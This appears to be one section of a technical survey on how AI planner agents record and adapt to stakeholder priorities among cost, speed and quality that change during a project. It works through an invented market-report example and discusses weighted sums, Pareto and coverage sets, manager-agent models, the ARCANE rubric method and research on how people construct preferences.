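# Planning for people whose priorities change during the work: cost, speed and quality in human-AI teams

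## What the planner has to do when priorities change midway

An AI planner takes a goal from a person, breaks it into tasks, assigns them to people and other AI agents, and revises the plan as the work goes on. The stakeholder is the person or group whose goal the work serves, and a worker is any person or machine that carries out an assigned task. Language models already work as planners in commercial products. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such models, describes main agents that create specialised subagents, delegate to them and combine their results. Almost all work of this kind involves trade-offs between cost, speed and quality, and the stakeholder's priorities among them may change before the work ends.

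Suppose a planner is producing a market report and can choose from four plans for finishing it. The numbers in this example are invented. Speed, cost and quality are the objectives, meaning things the stakeholder cares about and somebody can score. Each plan has a score from 0 to 1 on each objective. Higher is always better, so a high cost score means a cheap plan.

| Plan | Speed | Cost | Quality | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
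|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Cheap | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Thorough | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The stakeholder's preference weights say how much each objective counts, and they sum to one. At the start they stand at 0.2 for speed, 0.2 for cost and 0.6 for quality. To compare the plans, the planner multiplies each score by the weight of its objective and adds the results. The total is the plan's weighted sum. For Thorough:

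0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.57 = 0.67

The other three plans happen to tie at 0.48, so the planner starts on Thorough. Halfway through, the stakeholder decides that an early report matters more than a deep one, and the weights move to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Now the sums for Fast and Thorough are:

Fast: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.68

Thorough: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.19 = 0.37

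A planner that carries on with Thorough will deliver something worth 0.31 less than Fast, even if every worker does every task perfectly. (These totals compare whole plans from a standing start. They leave out what the planner loses by abandoning half-finished work.)

This example is a preference change because only the weights changed, while the plans' scores stayed the same. If a data supplier had raised its prices, the cost scores would have fallen, and the planner would have had to recompute its totals even though the stakeholder's priorities were the same. *ClawArena-Team* tests for factual changes like this, and 44 of its 258 rounds begin with new or replaced files that change the right answer. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026), a method for training software agents when preferences and budgets drift, makes the same distinction between "task drift", which changes what is desirable or allowed,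 and "environment drift", which changes how the world responds. It also lets the budget change separately from the weights. A stakeholder who says "spend less if you can" has changed a weight, while one who says "you may not spend more than this" has changed a limit. A planner that treats the limit as a weight could overspend to finish sooner.

The best plan can change before the ranking of objectives does. If the cost weight stays at 0.2 and weight shifts from quality to speed, Fast overtakes Thorough when speed reaches about 0.35, while quality is still the most important objective at about 0.45. So a planner that waits for the stakeholder to announce a new top priority may switch plans too late.

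### What weights can and cannot express

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a weight as how much one unit of value on an objective adds to the total. Weights therefore set an exchange rate between objectives. With speed at 0.6 and quality at 0.2, the stakeholder would give up 0.3 of quality for 0.1 of speed. That is a strong claim to make about a person, and it depends on how somebody drew up the 0-to-1 scales.

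The planner can compare some plans without weights. A plan is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on one. If a fifth plan in the table scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, Thorough would beat it on quality and match it on speed and cost, so the planner could discard it whatever the stakeholder's priorities turned out to be. Each of the original four plans beats every other on at least one objective, so all four are Pareto-optimal and the planner cannot rule any of them out this way.

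Balanced is Pareto-optimal, yet no set of weights makes it the winner. Averaging the scores of Fast, Cheap and Thorough in the proportions 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 gives 0.52 on speed, 0.54 on cost and 0.51 on quality, which is higher than Balanced on all three. So for any weights, at least one of those three plans must have a higher total than Balanced. But a stakeholder who rejects any plan that scores below 0.45 on anything would accept only Balanced, which a weighted sum will never select. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) notes this limitation and also that linear weights cannot enforce a strict priority order. It adds that researchers still use them almost everywhere because they are simple to compute and easy to read.

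### The planner's problem as a game

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, October 2025) models this situation formally, calling the planner a Manager Agent. The stakeholder keeps control of the high-level objectives and oversight, while the manager runs the work from moment to moment on its own. The paper calls this having a human "on the loop", whereas a human "in the loop" must intervene in most critical decisions. The arrangement saves the stakeholder's time and means that a good deal of work can go ahead between conversations.

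The model is a partially observable stochastic game, a standard formalism for several agents making decisions over a series of steps. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) gives a general definition. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and the combined actions and chance determine the next state of the shared situation. Each agent then receives its own reward and an observation that may reveal only part of the state. Masters and colleagues chose a game over a simpler single-agent model because workers also make decisions and may put their own assigned tasks ahead of the project.

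The state has five parts, which they write as ⟨G, W, C, X, U⟩:

- G is the task graph. Its nodes are tasks, each with a status, an owner and the progress so far, and its arrows say which tasks must wait for which. In the market report, "write the summary" waits for "analyse the survey".
- W is the set of available workers, with their capabilities, current assignments, availability and cost rates.
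- C is the record of communications among the agents.
- X is the register of artifacts, meaning whatever the tasks have produced so far: documents, code, data.
- U is the stakeholder's preference weights. They can change over time, and the agents may see them fully or only in part.

The manager's reward depends on U, which is part of the state. The reward includes a bonus for completing the workflow and penalties for breaking constraints, and it can include time, cost and quality, weighted by U. The manager sees the task graph and the chat history, but Masters and colleagues list stakeholder preferences among the things it may not directly observe. So the weights can move from 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 to 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, reducing the value of finishing Thorough from 0.67 to 0.37, without changing anything the manager sees.

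A planner can respond to this in three ways. It can gather information, for instance by inspecting a task's logs and outputs or reading the chat history attached to it. It can modify the graph by adding or removing tasks, changing which task depends on which, or splitting a large task into smaller ones. And it can assign tasks to workers and send messages. Switching the market report from Thorough to Fast would probably take all three. The planner would find out how far the survey analysis has got, cut the second round of interviews, and tell the analyst who was about to start on them. No manager action sets U, but the planner can learn what the stakeholder wants, most directly by asking. In the simulator that Masters and colleagues released with the paper, soliciting trade-offs is listed as one use of a message, along with a note that the scoring penalizes messages.

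The model leaves open whether to apply the weights at each step or only at delivery. Bui and Huynh's objective adds up the rewards from each step, using the weights that hold at that step. Under that objective, a planner that stayed with Thorough would score half of 0.67 plus half of 0.37, or 0.52, if the plan earned its value evenly across the job. If only the weights at delivery count, it scores 0.37. The delivery weights seem right for a market report, which is of little use until it arrives. The running total makes more sense for a help desk or a warehouse, where each day's work has its own value and a late change of priorities does less damage.

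What counts as a solution depends on the workers. If the planner can assume that workers behave in one of a known set of ways, it should maximise its own expected total reward against that set. If workers learn and adapt, as people do, Masters and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Among equilibria, they suggest one that is Pareto-optimal across agents, meaning that no other combination would raise one agent's return without lowering another's. This use of the term differs from the one above, which compares plans on speed, cost and quality.

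### Two ways to put the stakeholder in the model

Masters and colleagues offer two ways to model a change in priorities. The more general one makes the stakeholder another agent in the game, with a partial view of the state, a set of actions and a reward. The actions can include everything the manager can do, plus talking to the manager and updating U. The simpler one treats the stakeholder as passive, so nobody chooses the change. The weights change from one step to the next under the same rules as the rest of the state. The state includes the clock, so these rules can depend on the time.

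What a planner can learn to do depends on whether the stakeholder is an agent or is passive, with priorities that change on a fixed timetable. An agent may read a draft at the halfway point, decide it is already good enough, and shift weight to speed. The planner could bring that change forward by showing the draft earlier, and it could ask the stakeholder questions and get answers. With a passive stakeholder, the planner can only predict the change or react to it, but this version is easier to analyse and to repeat in an experiment. The released simulator falls between the two. Its stakeholder is an agent who can answer questions, but for workflows with changing preferences the designers specify in advance the steps at which the weights change and what they change to. According to DeepFlow's *Manager Agent Gym*, the simulator's project page, the manager sees the stakeholder through a "public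 profile".

Both options assume that a list of weights can represent what the stakeholder wants. In one of the simulator's legal workflows, the weights are governance 35%, compliance 25%, quality 20%, speed 10% and cost 10%. *ARCANE* (2025), which also has a stakeholder, a manager and workers, instead assumes a hidden function that ranks possible outputs by how satisfied the stakeholder would be with them. The manager never sees this function, which may drift, and has to learn about it by eliciting preferences. Even this requires a lot of the stakeholder, who must be able to compare any two outputs and do so consistently, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. Providing weights requires more of the stakeholder, but it gives the planner something to adjust when priorities change.

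### Why existing methods leave a gap

Masters and colleagues name four open research problems for manager agents. One is the problem in the market report, which is how to balance cost, speed and quality for a stakeholder who can re-rank them during the work. They argue that two research traditions each address part of this problem.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and reward, with a separate reward for each objective. Some methods combine the rewards in a weighted sum, while others learn a set of policies that represent different trade-offs. According to Masters and colleagues, both kinds take the objectives as given in advance and "break when preference weights shift online".

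That charge is fair to a policy trained for one set of weights, which is the planner that keeps working on Thorough, but it is too broad because researchers in this tradition have studied changing weights for two decades. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, stored a small number of policies and chose among them as the weights changed. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network that takes the current weights as an input. Hayes and colleagues give people changing their minds as one reason to use multi-objective methods, since a system with a single objective needs retraining or updating when that happens. *PROMO* (2026) reports a single policy that accepts new objective weights while running on a real four-legged robot.

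The criticism still partly holds, however, because these methods adapt only once somebody supplies the new weights. Bui and Huynh, writing a year after Masters and colleagues, find that most existing methods still treat the weights and budget they receive as reliable, although in deployment those signals may be late, noisy or incomplete. The robot's operator can enter new weights directly, but the market report's stakeholder is more likely to write "can we get this out sooner?" The planner then has to work out whether that means a speed weight of 0.6 or 0.3, or is just passing frustration, and apply any change across a graph of half-done tasks that belong to other people.

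The criticism holds up better against the other tradition, which learns from human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of outputs, and a model learns to score the preferred output higher. Developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. The score is a single number that may reflect both speed and quality but does not separate them, so there is no speed weight to increase when the stakeholder gets impatient. Masters and colleagues make the same criticism of training on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check replaces the learned score.

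The score also stays fixed when preferences change. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out that standard methods treat a real change in preferences as noise in the data. Suppose a stakeholder compares Thorough with Fast twenty times, choosing Thorough the first ten times and Fast the last ten. A standard model fitted to all twenty comparisons scores the plans equally and predicts a 50% chance of either choice, although the stakeholder was never undecided. Son and colleagues propose giving older comparisons less weight. If each step back in time multiplies a comparison's weight by 0.9, the estimated probability that the stakeholder prefers Fast is about 0.74. That is a clear improvement, but still low for someone who has chosen Fast ten times in a row. The method also still produces a single score, and they designed it for training on past data before release,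 which is a different problem from handling a change midway through a job. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) likewise points out that the standard approach assumes preferences are stable and uniform enough for one global objective, and proposes using response times as an additional clue.

Masters and colleagues ask how a manager agent could learn a policy that adapts efficiently to changing preferences over several objectives "without requiring costly retraining". They see two possible starting points. The planner might use a few of the stakeholder's corrections to infer how much weight each objective now has. Or it might do the re-weighting itself and give each worker a task with a single objective, so that an analyst, for example, is told only to finish by Thursday and doesn't have to consider the trade-off. Neither technique was established for teams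 of agents when they wrote, and in their own simulator, managers built on GPT-5 struggled to achieve goals, respect constraints and finish quickly at the same time.

Much of the difficulty lies in what the planner does during the job rather than in its training. It has to record the stakeholder's priorities at the start, prepare for others that might replace them, and decide whether a question is worth the stakeholder's time and when to ask it. Then it has to notice that priorities have changed, judge whether to act on the change, and revise a plan that is already partly carried out. The people who deploy the planner also need a way to test whether it can do all this.

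## Recording priorities at the start, and why the record is incomplete

A planner needs a record of the stakeholder's priorities before work begins. It uses the record to choose a first plan and can only recognise a later change by comparing the record with what the stakeholder currently wants. A stakeholder can state priorities in at least five forms.

| Form | Example for the market report | What it can express | What it costs the stakeholder | How it fails |
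|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Speed 0.2, cost 0.2, quality 0.6 | How much of one objective to give up for another | Difficult trade-off judgements | The numbers mean nothing without their scales, and they can never select some compromises |
| Hard limits | "By the 14th, for under $20,000" | What the stakeholder will not accept at any price | One familiar number per limit | They do not rank the plans that pass, and sometimes no plan passes |
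| Strict ranking | Quality, then speed, then cost | Which objective wins every conflict | Almost nothing | A tiny gain on the top objective outweighs any loss on the others |
| Example choices | "I'd take Thorough over Fast" | Overall judgements, including ones that are hard to put into words | A few quick comparisons, or many if the planner needs precise weights | A few choices fit many different weights |
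| Rubric (a list of checkable criteria with weights) | "Revenue totals match the source: 20 points" | Specific features of the finished work | A conversation, or the drafting of about ten criteria | Anything missing from the list counts for nothing |

The easiest way to state priorities is to name the most important one, but it is also the crudest. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of two decades of experiments on choice, notes that picking whatever is best on the most important attribute takes less mental effort than making explicit trade-offs, and is easier to justify. So stakeholders naturally say "quality comes first", but few of them mean that a planner should choose Thorough even if its quality fell to 0.51, only 0.01 above Balanced's, while its speed stayed at 0.2, as a planner that took them literally would.

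Example choices avoid this problem, but each one gives little information. If the stakeholder prefers Thorough to Fast, Thorough's 0.55 advantage in quality must outweigh its 0.7 disadvantage in speed (the plans cost the same), so the quality weight must be at least 1.27 times the speed weight. If the stakeholder also prefers Fast to Cheap, the speed weight must be greater than the cost weight. These two choices still allow any speed weight from just above 0 to 0.44.

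The simplest way to combine the forms is to apply the limits first, then use weights to rank the plans that pass. The result may surprise the stakeholder. With the starting weights, Thorough wins at 0.67, but requiring a speed score of at least 0.3 eliminates it and leaves three plans tied at 0.48.

### What no set of weights can express

If the stakeholder wants a sensible compromise and gives each objective a weight of one third, Fast and Cheap tie for first place at 0.533, Thorough gets 0.483, and Balanced, which looks like the compromise, comes last at 0.467. No other weights would put Balanced first, because a mix of the other three plans beats it on every objective. For example, an equal mix scores 0.467 on speed, 0.5 on cost and 0.583 on quality, while Balanced scores 0.45, 0.45 and 0.5. Balanced is still Pareto-optimal because the mix is not itself a plan, since nobody can deliver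 a third of each report.

A minimum threshold on every objective selects Balanced if it is set above 0.3 and no higher than 0.45. The stakeholder could also get Balanced by asking for the plan whose worst score is highest. Thresholds match how people often decide. Slovic credits Herbert Simon with observing that decision makers aim for a satisfactory level of achievement, which need not be the maximum. The weakness of thresholds is that they rule out near misses. At 0.46, the planner would reject all four plans, although Balanced misses by only 0.01 on speed and cost.

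The weighted sum comes from multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis that Keeney and Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). In its general form a plan's value is

V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

where each x is a measured result, such as days or dollars, each v converts that result to a common scale, and each w is a weight. The conversion need not be a straight line: getting the report on day 2 instead of day 3 may matter more than day 9 instead of day 10. But adding the terms makes sense only if the stakeholder's trade-offs between any two objectives do not depend on the others. A stakeholder with a board meeting on the 14th might pay $5,000 for a deeper analysis that arrives on the 12th and nothing for the same analysis on the 16th. For that person the exchange rate between cost and quality depends on speed. No fixed weights can represent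 this, but a hard deadline can.

### Why a weight needs a range

In the running example, the stakeholder ends up with weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.2 each for cost and quality. If the speed scale runs from 1 day (best) to 10 days (worst), the penalty for each day of delay is 0.6 ÷ 9, or about 0.067. If it runs from 1 day to 4 days, the penalty is 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.2, which is three times as large even though the stakeholder gave the same weights.

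A planner can easily do this by accident, by discarding the slowest plans and stretching the scale to fit the ones that remain. Suppose the cost scale runs from $5,000 to $20,000 and its whole range is worth 0.2. On the 10-day scale, the planner would spend up to $5,000 to save a day. On the 4-day scale, with the same weights, the planner would spend up to $15,000. Parnell and Trainor (2009), who work on engineering trade-offs, report that many analysts unfamiliar with the theory assess weights from importance alone and ignore the range.

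In swing weighting, the stakeholder judges how much each improvement matters over its full range, from worst to best. The planner describes an imaginary plan that is worst on everything: 10 days, $20,000 and a thin summary. It then asks which of the three the stakeholder would first change from worst to best. If the stakeholder chooses to cut the time from 10 days to 1, that swing gets 100 points. The stakeholder rates the other swings against it, perhaps giving 33 points to the move from $20,000 to $5,000 and 33 to the move from a thin summary to a full analysis. Dividing each score by the total of 166 gives weights of roughly 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the slowest plan takes only 4 days, the speed swing covers a third as many days and should get about 33 points. The weights then become one third each, but a saved day is still worth about $5,000.

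In practice, people adjust their weights to the range less than they should. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking for weights. Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Swing weights and weights inferred from trade-off questions did, but less than the theory requires. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) puts Fischer's results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the right amount. Direct ratings score 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-off questions 0.63 to 0.78.

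An index of 0.62 may not be enough. Monat describes a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each, choosing between three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive car is best on everything except price. If the planner stretches each scale to fit the three cars but keeps the weights unchanged, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 out of 10 to 3.0 because of a $200 difference. With fully corrected weights, the most expensive wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With weights corrected to an index of 0.62, the cheapest still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat built the example to show the problem, and in most decisions the error would not change the winner. But project plans often have one heavily weighted objective on which the remaining options barely differ.

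Monat's remedy is to fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst results the stakeholder can imagine, regardless of the available options, and then ask for plain importance weights. Fixed ends suit a planner because the weights keep their meaning when the available plans change during a job. Monat doubts that fixed ends should be combined with swing weighting, because this would count the range twice. That objection seems mistaken, because the weight in a weighted sum is the value of moving from one end of the scale to the other, wherever the ends are, and swing weighting measures that value. A careful record would therefore include each weight with both ends of its scale, in days or dollars.

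### Preferences that take shape during the questions

Better questions help only if people already have a settled preference. According to one description, Keeney and Raiffa's book shows how a decision maker "can systematically probe his true feelings". Much of the psychology since then suggests that people often work out their preferences while answering. *Constructive processes in decision making*, a chapter of Payne, Bettman and Johnson's book *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, starts from the idea that people have a range of strategies for deciding and choose among them by weighing costs and benefits. Different questions can therefore lead people to use different strategies and give different answers.

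The best-known evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

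Someone with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the students (73%) put the higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Carelessness would have produced errors in both directions, but 83% of the students never priced the safer bet higher after choosing the riskier one. Indifference doesn't explain it either, since the students rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't.

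Those bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another version with 14 students, real payouts and three rounds of answers, reminding the students of their earlier answers before the last round. Six students reversed every time they could, and five did so sometimes. In interviews afterwards, the experimenter pressed 11 of them to resolve the contradiction, if necessary by showing how a trader could exploit it to take their points without playing a bet. Nine eventually changed an answer, and two refused. In one transcribed interview, the student had chosen the safer bet all three times but priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550.

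Their explanation is that asking for a price draws attention to money. People start from the amount they could win and adjust down too little for the odds. When they choose between options instead, they have no such starting point and give the odds more weight. A planner could cause the same effect by asking "how much extra would you pay to have this a day sooner?" in one conversation and "Fast or Thorough?" in another.

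Slovic also describes an experiment closer to project planning, by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988). People chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same table with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive, a method known as matching. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Fischer and Hawkins found the same pattern for options that differed on attributes such as price and quality, in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993). The most important attribute counted for more in choices than in matching, and rating scales fell in between.

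If a planner infers weights from choices at the start and from matching questions halfway through, the quality weight may drop even though the stakeholder's priorities are the same. The planner may then mistake the drop for a real change in priorities. It can reduce this risk by noting how it asked each question and asking the same way next time.

Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to where they had started within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They suggest that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. The weights a stakeholder states while choosing Thorough may therefore favour it more than the weights the same person would state a few days later.

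It is less clear how far these findings apply to experienced stakeholders. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eliminated preference reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A manager who commissions a market report every month gets some repetition and feedback, unlike one commissioning a first report. Training may also help. In *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, two managers of oyster habitats practised the methods before applying them, and gave weights that appeared free of the bias towards the most important attribute. But this evidence comes from only two people, and few stakeholders would take a course before ordering a report.

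Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, conclude that measuring preferences is more like architecture than archaeology, because the questioner helps to build the values, and that the questioner should therefore follow a "building code". This responsibility is uncomfortable for a planner because it can't ask about priorities without influencing the answer, at least when the decision is unfamiliar, and it often already has its own plan in mind.

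### Objectives the stakeholder forgets to mention

So far the planner has known which objectives to ask about. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether people can list what matters to them. They asked business students to write down every objective relevant to choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 possible objectives and matched them to the ones they had written.

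The 62 students who completed the exercise ticked 13.6 objectives on average, 7.6 of which had not appeared in any form on their own lists. Of these students, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they considered most important, and 10% had left out the most important one.

More time did not solve the problem. Another group of 28 students, who were choosing summer internships at the time, had a week to think about their objectives and a reminder partway through. They still missed, on average, 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the importance of the forgotten objectives at 6.8 on a nine-point scale, and the remembered ones at 7.4. A long list probably does inflate the count, but the students were not calling everything important. They gave only 2.9 to an irrelevant objective that the researchers added at the rating stage.

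An objective that nobody mentions gets a weight of zero. The market report's stakeholder may also care that the figures can be compared with last year's, or that no competitor learns of the survey, and realise this only when a draft ignores it. The planner would see this as a change of priorities, although the stakeholder would have agreed on the first day that the objective mattered if anyone had asked. A checklist of objectives from similar jobs can help, since recognising an objective is easier than recalling it. Bond and colleagues note that such lists take time to make and are rarely available. Language models can now draft them in seconds, so the main limit is how much the stakeholder is willing to read.

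### ARCANE: turning a conversation into a rubric

*ARCANE*, which Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht published in December 2025, trains a manager to do much of this recording. The manager starts with a task description that includes a statement of preferences. Before work begins, it asks the stakeholder a few questions in ordinary language and turns the answers into a rubric whose weights sum to one. A checker scores the finished work from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the total is the weighted sum of these scores. Some checkers are code that confirms, for example, that a file opens or that totals match, and others are language models that judge qualities such as tone. The worker receives the rubric as instructions, and the manager can use it to rank several attempts at the same task. Stakeholders can read the rubric and edit any criterion or weight.

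One of the paper's examples is a rubric for a healthcare financial report. It gives 25 points for basic structure, 50 for accuracy (20 of them for revenue totals that match the source) and 25 for tone, recommendations and formatting. This is far more specific than "quality 0.6", but it is still a weighted sum, so points earned elsewhere can still offset a serious error. A report whose only fault is wrong revenue totals scores 0.80, while one with correct figures but the wrong tone, no usable recommendations and rough formatting scores 0.75. The manager would therefore deliver the report with the wrong figures. A stakeholder who could never accept that needs a hard limit on accuracy, which the scoring formula can't represent.

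Questions take up the stakeholder's time, so the training includes a penalty for them:

burden = log(1 + 0.1 × easy + 0.5 × medium + hard) ÷ log 16

where "easy", "medium" and "hard" are the numbers of questions of each kind, as classified by the simulated stakeholder. One hard question gives a burden of 0.25, the same as ten easy ones, and fifteen hard questions give 1. A second hard question adds only 0.15 because the logarithm flattens out. That shape is debatable, since a busy person may find the tenth question more annoying than the first. The size of the penalty is also unclear. The appendix says that one question cost about 18% of the reward and ten cost 60%, but it also lists a multiplier of 0.05, under which even fifteen hard questions would subtract only 0.05. (Whether a particular question is worth its cost is a separate calculation, called the value of information.)

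In the first stage of training, a large reasoning model writes imaginary conversations between a manager and a stakeholder, each ending in a reference rubric, and a small language model, Qwen3-8B, learns to reproduce them. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the manager writes four rubrics for the same task and a worker attempts the task once with each. The training procedure scores the four results against the true rubric, written by expert annotators, and subtracts penalties for burdening the stakeholder and for slow or expensive checks. It then makes the manager more likely to write rubrics like those that scored above the group's average. If the four scores were 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, it would reinforce the last two and discourage the first two. The manager also gets extra practice on the tasks where it did worst.

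The researchers used 219 tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic professional assignments that end in files such as spreadsheets and reports. They trained on 175 and held out 44 for testing. These are the average scores under the true rubric:

| Guidance | One attempt | Best of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Rubric after the first training stage | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Rubric after both stages | 0.62 | 0.74 |
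| True rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With one attempt, the learned rubrics helped only slightly. Most of the benefit appeared with eight attempts, which suggests that the rubrics were more useful for picking good work than for instructing the worker. However, the main text describes the learned rubric as being used to choose among the eight attempts, while the appendix gives the main measure as the highest true score among them. If the appendix is correct, the eight-attempt figures assume that the best attempt was always chosen. The second training stage improved the average, but its rubrics did better than the first stage's on 22 tasks and worse on 19.

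*ARCANE* also measures how closely each rubric's ranking of eight outputs matches the true ranking, with mistakes near the top counting most. Agreement was 0.80 for rubrics that an untrained model wrote from the task description alone, 0.81 after the first training stage and 0.87 after both. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because putting two outputs with true scores of 0.8 and 0.4 in the wrong order still scores 0.86 on the same measure. They also don't show how much the questions contributed, because the rubrics written without a conversation came from an untrained model. Agreement rose most in legal work and in content and communication, barely changed in data analysis, and fell by 8% in operational tasks.

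The largest limitation of *ARCANE* is that its stakeholder is simulated and answers from a complete and stable set of preferences. The students in the experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic and by Bond and colleagues had no such set, so *ARCANE* shows only that a manager can recover priorities that already exist in full, which is the easier part of the problem. The tests also used one worker at a time, so they do not show whether a rubric can keep a whole team consistent. The training has no safeguard against criteria that merely tend to accompany good work, such as a long list of references.

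Editable weights should make it possible to respond to changed preferences without retraining, which the paper presents as a main advantage. But none of its experiments changes a stakeholder's preferences partway through a task. The manager asks all its questions before the work starts, and Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht leave revising the rubric during the work to future research.

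## Preparing plans and policies for priorities not yet known

A stakeholder's priorities may change even if the planner has recorded them carefully, so it helps to prepare for new ones. The planner can keep a set of plans that includes a good one for any weights the stakeholder might give to cost, speed and quality. Alternatively, its developers can train a single policy that takes the weights as an input and acts differently when they change.

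### A set of plans for every weighting

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a public transport system that aims to reduce both travel time and pollution. The operator pays for pollution with credits whose price keeps changing, and computing a new plan every day may be infeasible. Instead, the operator can compute a set of plans in advance that includes an optimal one for every possible price. Choosing among them each day takes only a little arithmetic.

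When the total is a weighted sum, researchers call such a set a convex coverage set. For every possible set of weights w, it contains a plan p such that

w · V(p) ≥ w · V(q) for every available plan q

where V(p) is the list of p's scores and w · V(p) is its weighted sum. Each plan in the set must also be best for at least some weights.

In the market report, the planner can find the convex coverage set by comparing plans in pairs. Fast and Cheap have the same quality, so Fast beats Cheap whenever speed outweighs cost. Thorough beats Fast only when the quality weight is more than 1.27 times the speed weight. Cheap beats Thorough when 0.1 × speed weight + 0.6 × cost weight exceeds 0.55 × quality weight. Balanced never wins, because a mix of the other three beats it on every objective. The set is therefore Fast, Cheap and Thorough.

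| Plan | Best when | Share of all possible weights | Total with 0.8 on its strongest objective and 0.1 on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Speed weight is above the cost weight and above 0.79 × quality weight | 37% | 0.79 |
| Cheap | Cost weight is above the speed weight, and it beats Thorough | 35% | 0.79 |
| Thorough | Quality weight is above 1.27 × speed weight, and it beats Cheap | 28% | 0.81 |

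The three plans tie at weights of about 0.31 for speed, 0.31 for cost and 0.39 for quality. Near that point, a small change in the weights can change which plan scores highest, but choosing the wrong plan lowers the score only slightly. The loss is much larger when one objective has most of the weight. With 0.8 on cost and 0.1 on each of the others, Cheap scores 0.79 and Fast scores 0.37.

If the stakeholder might insist on a minimum score for each objective, the planner should also keep Balanced. Hayes and colleagues call this larger set a Pareto coverage set. It contains a best plan for any stakeholder who always prefers more of each objective, however they combine the objectives. For the market report, it includes all four plans.

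The planner can also show the set to the stakeholder instead of asking for weights. Roijers and colleagues point out that choosing from actual alternatives can be much easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs. This would suit a stakeholder who can't put a dollar value on a day but knows which report to order.

However, Roijers and colleagues note that which policies belong in a coverage set can depend on where the work begins. Halfway through Thorough, the planner can no longer deliver Fast on day two. It can only choose among ways of finishing a half-done report, each with its own scores, so it needs to recompute the set as the work proceeds.

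### From stored policies to one network

The market report's planner already has scores for its plans. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn good behaviour by trial and error, and starting from scratch every time the weights change is slow. Natarajan and Tadepalli posed this problem in 2005 and suggested that a small number of optimal policies might cover the infinitely many possible weights well, as three plans do for the market report.

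Natarajan and Tadepalli's agent stores each policy it learns together with the policy's expected total on every objective. When the weights change, it scores the stored policies with the new weights and keeps improving the best one. Suppose it has learned to produce Fast and Thorough, and the weights move to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Fast now scores 0.58 and Thorough 0.52, so the agent starts from Fast. They tested the method on network routing and on a version of Buridan's ass, the puzzle about a donkey that cannot choose between two piles of food.

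That method keeps its values in a table, which becomes impractical when the agent's input is a camera image. Abels and colleagues, in a 2018 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2019, replaced the table with what they call a conditioned network. It works as follows:

1. The network receives the current state, such as an image, and the current weights.
2. For each available action, it outputs a vector of Q-values. A Q-value is the total the agent can expect on one objective if it takes that action and then acts well for the given weights.
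3. The agent takes the action whose vector has the highest weighted sum. Occasionally it takes a random action in order to explore.
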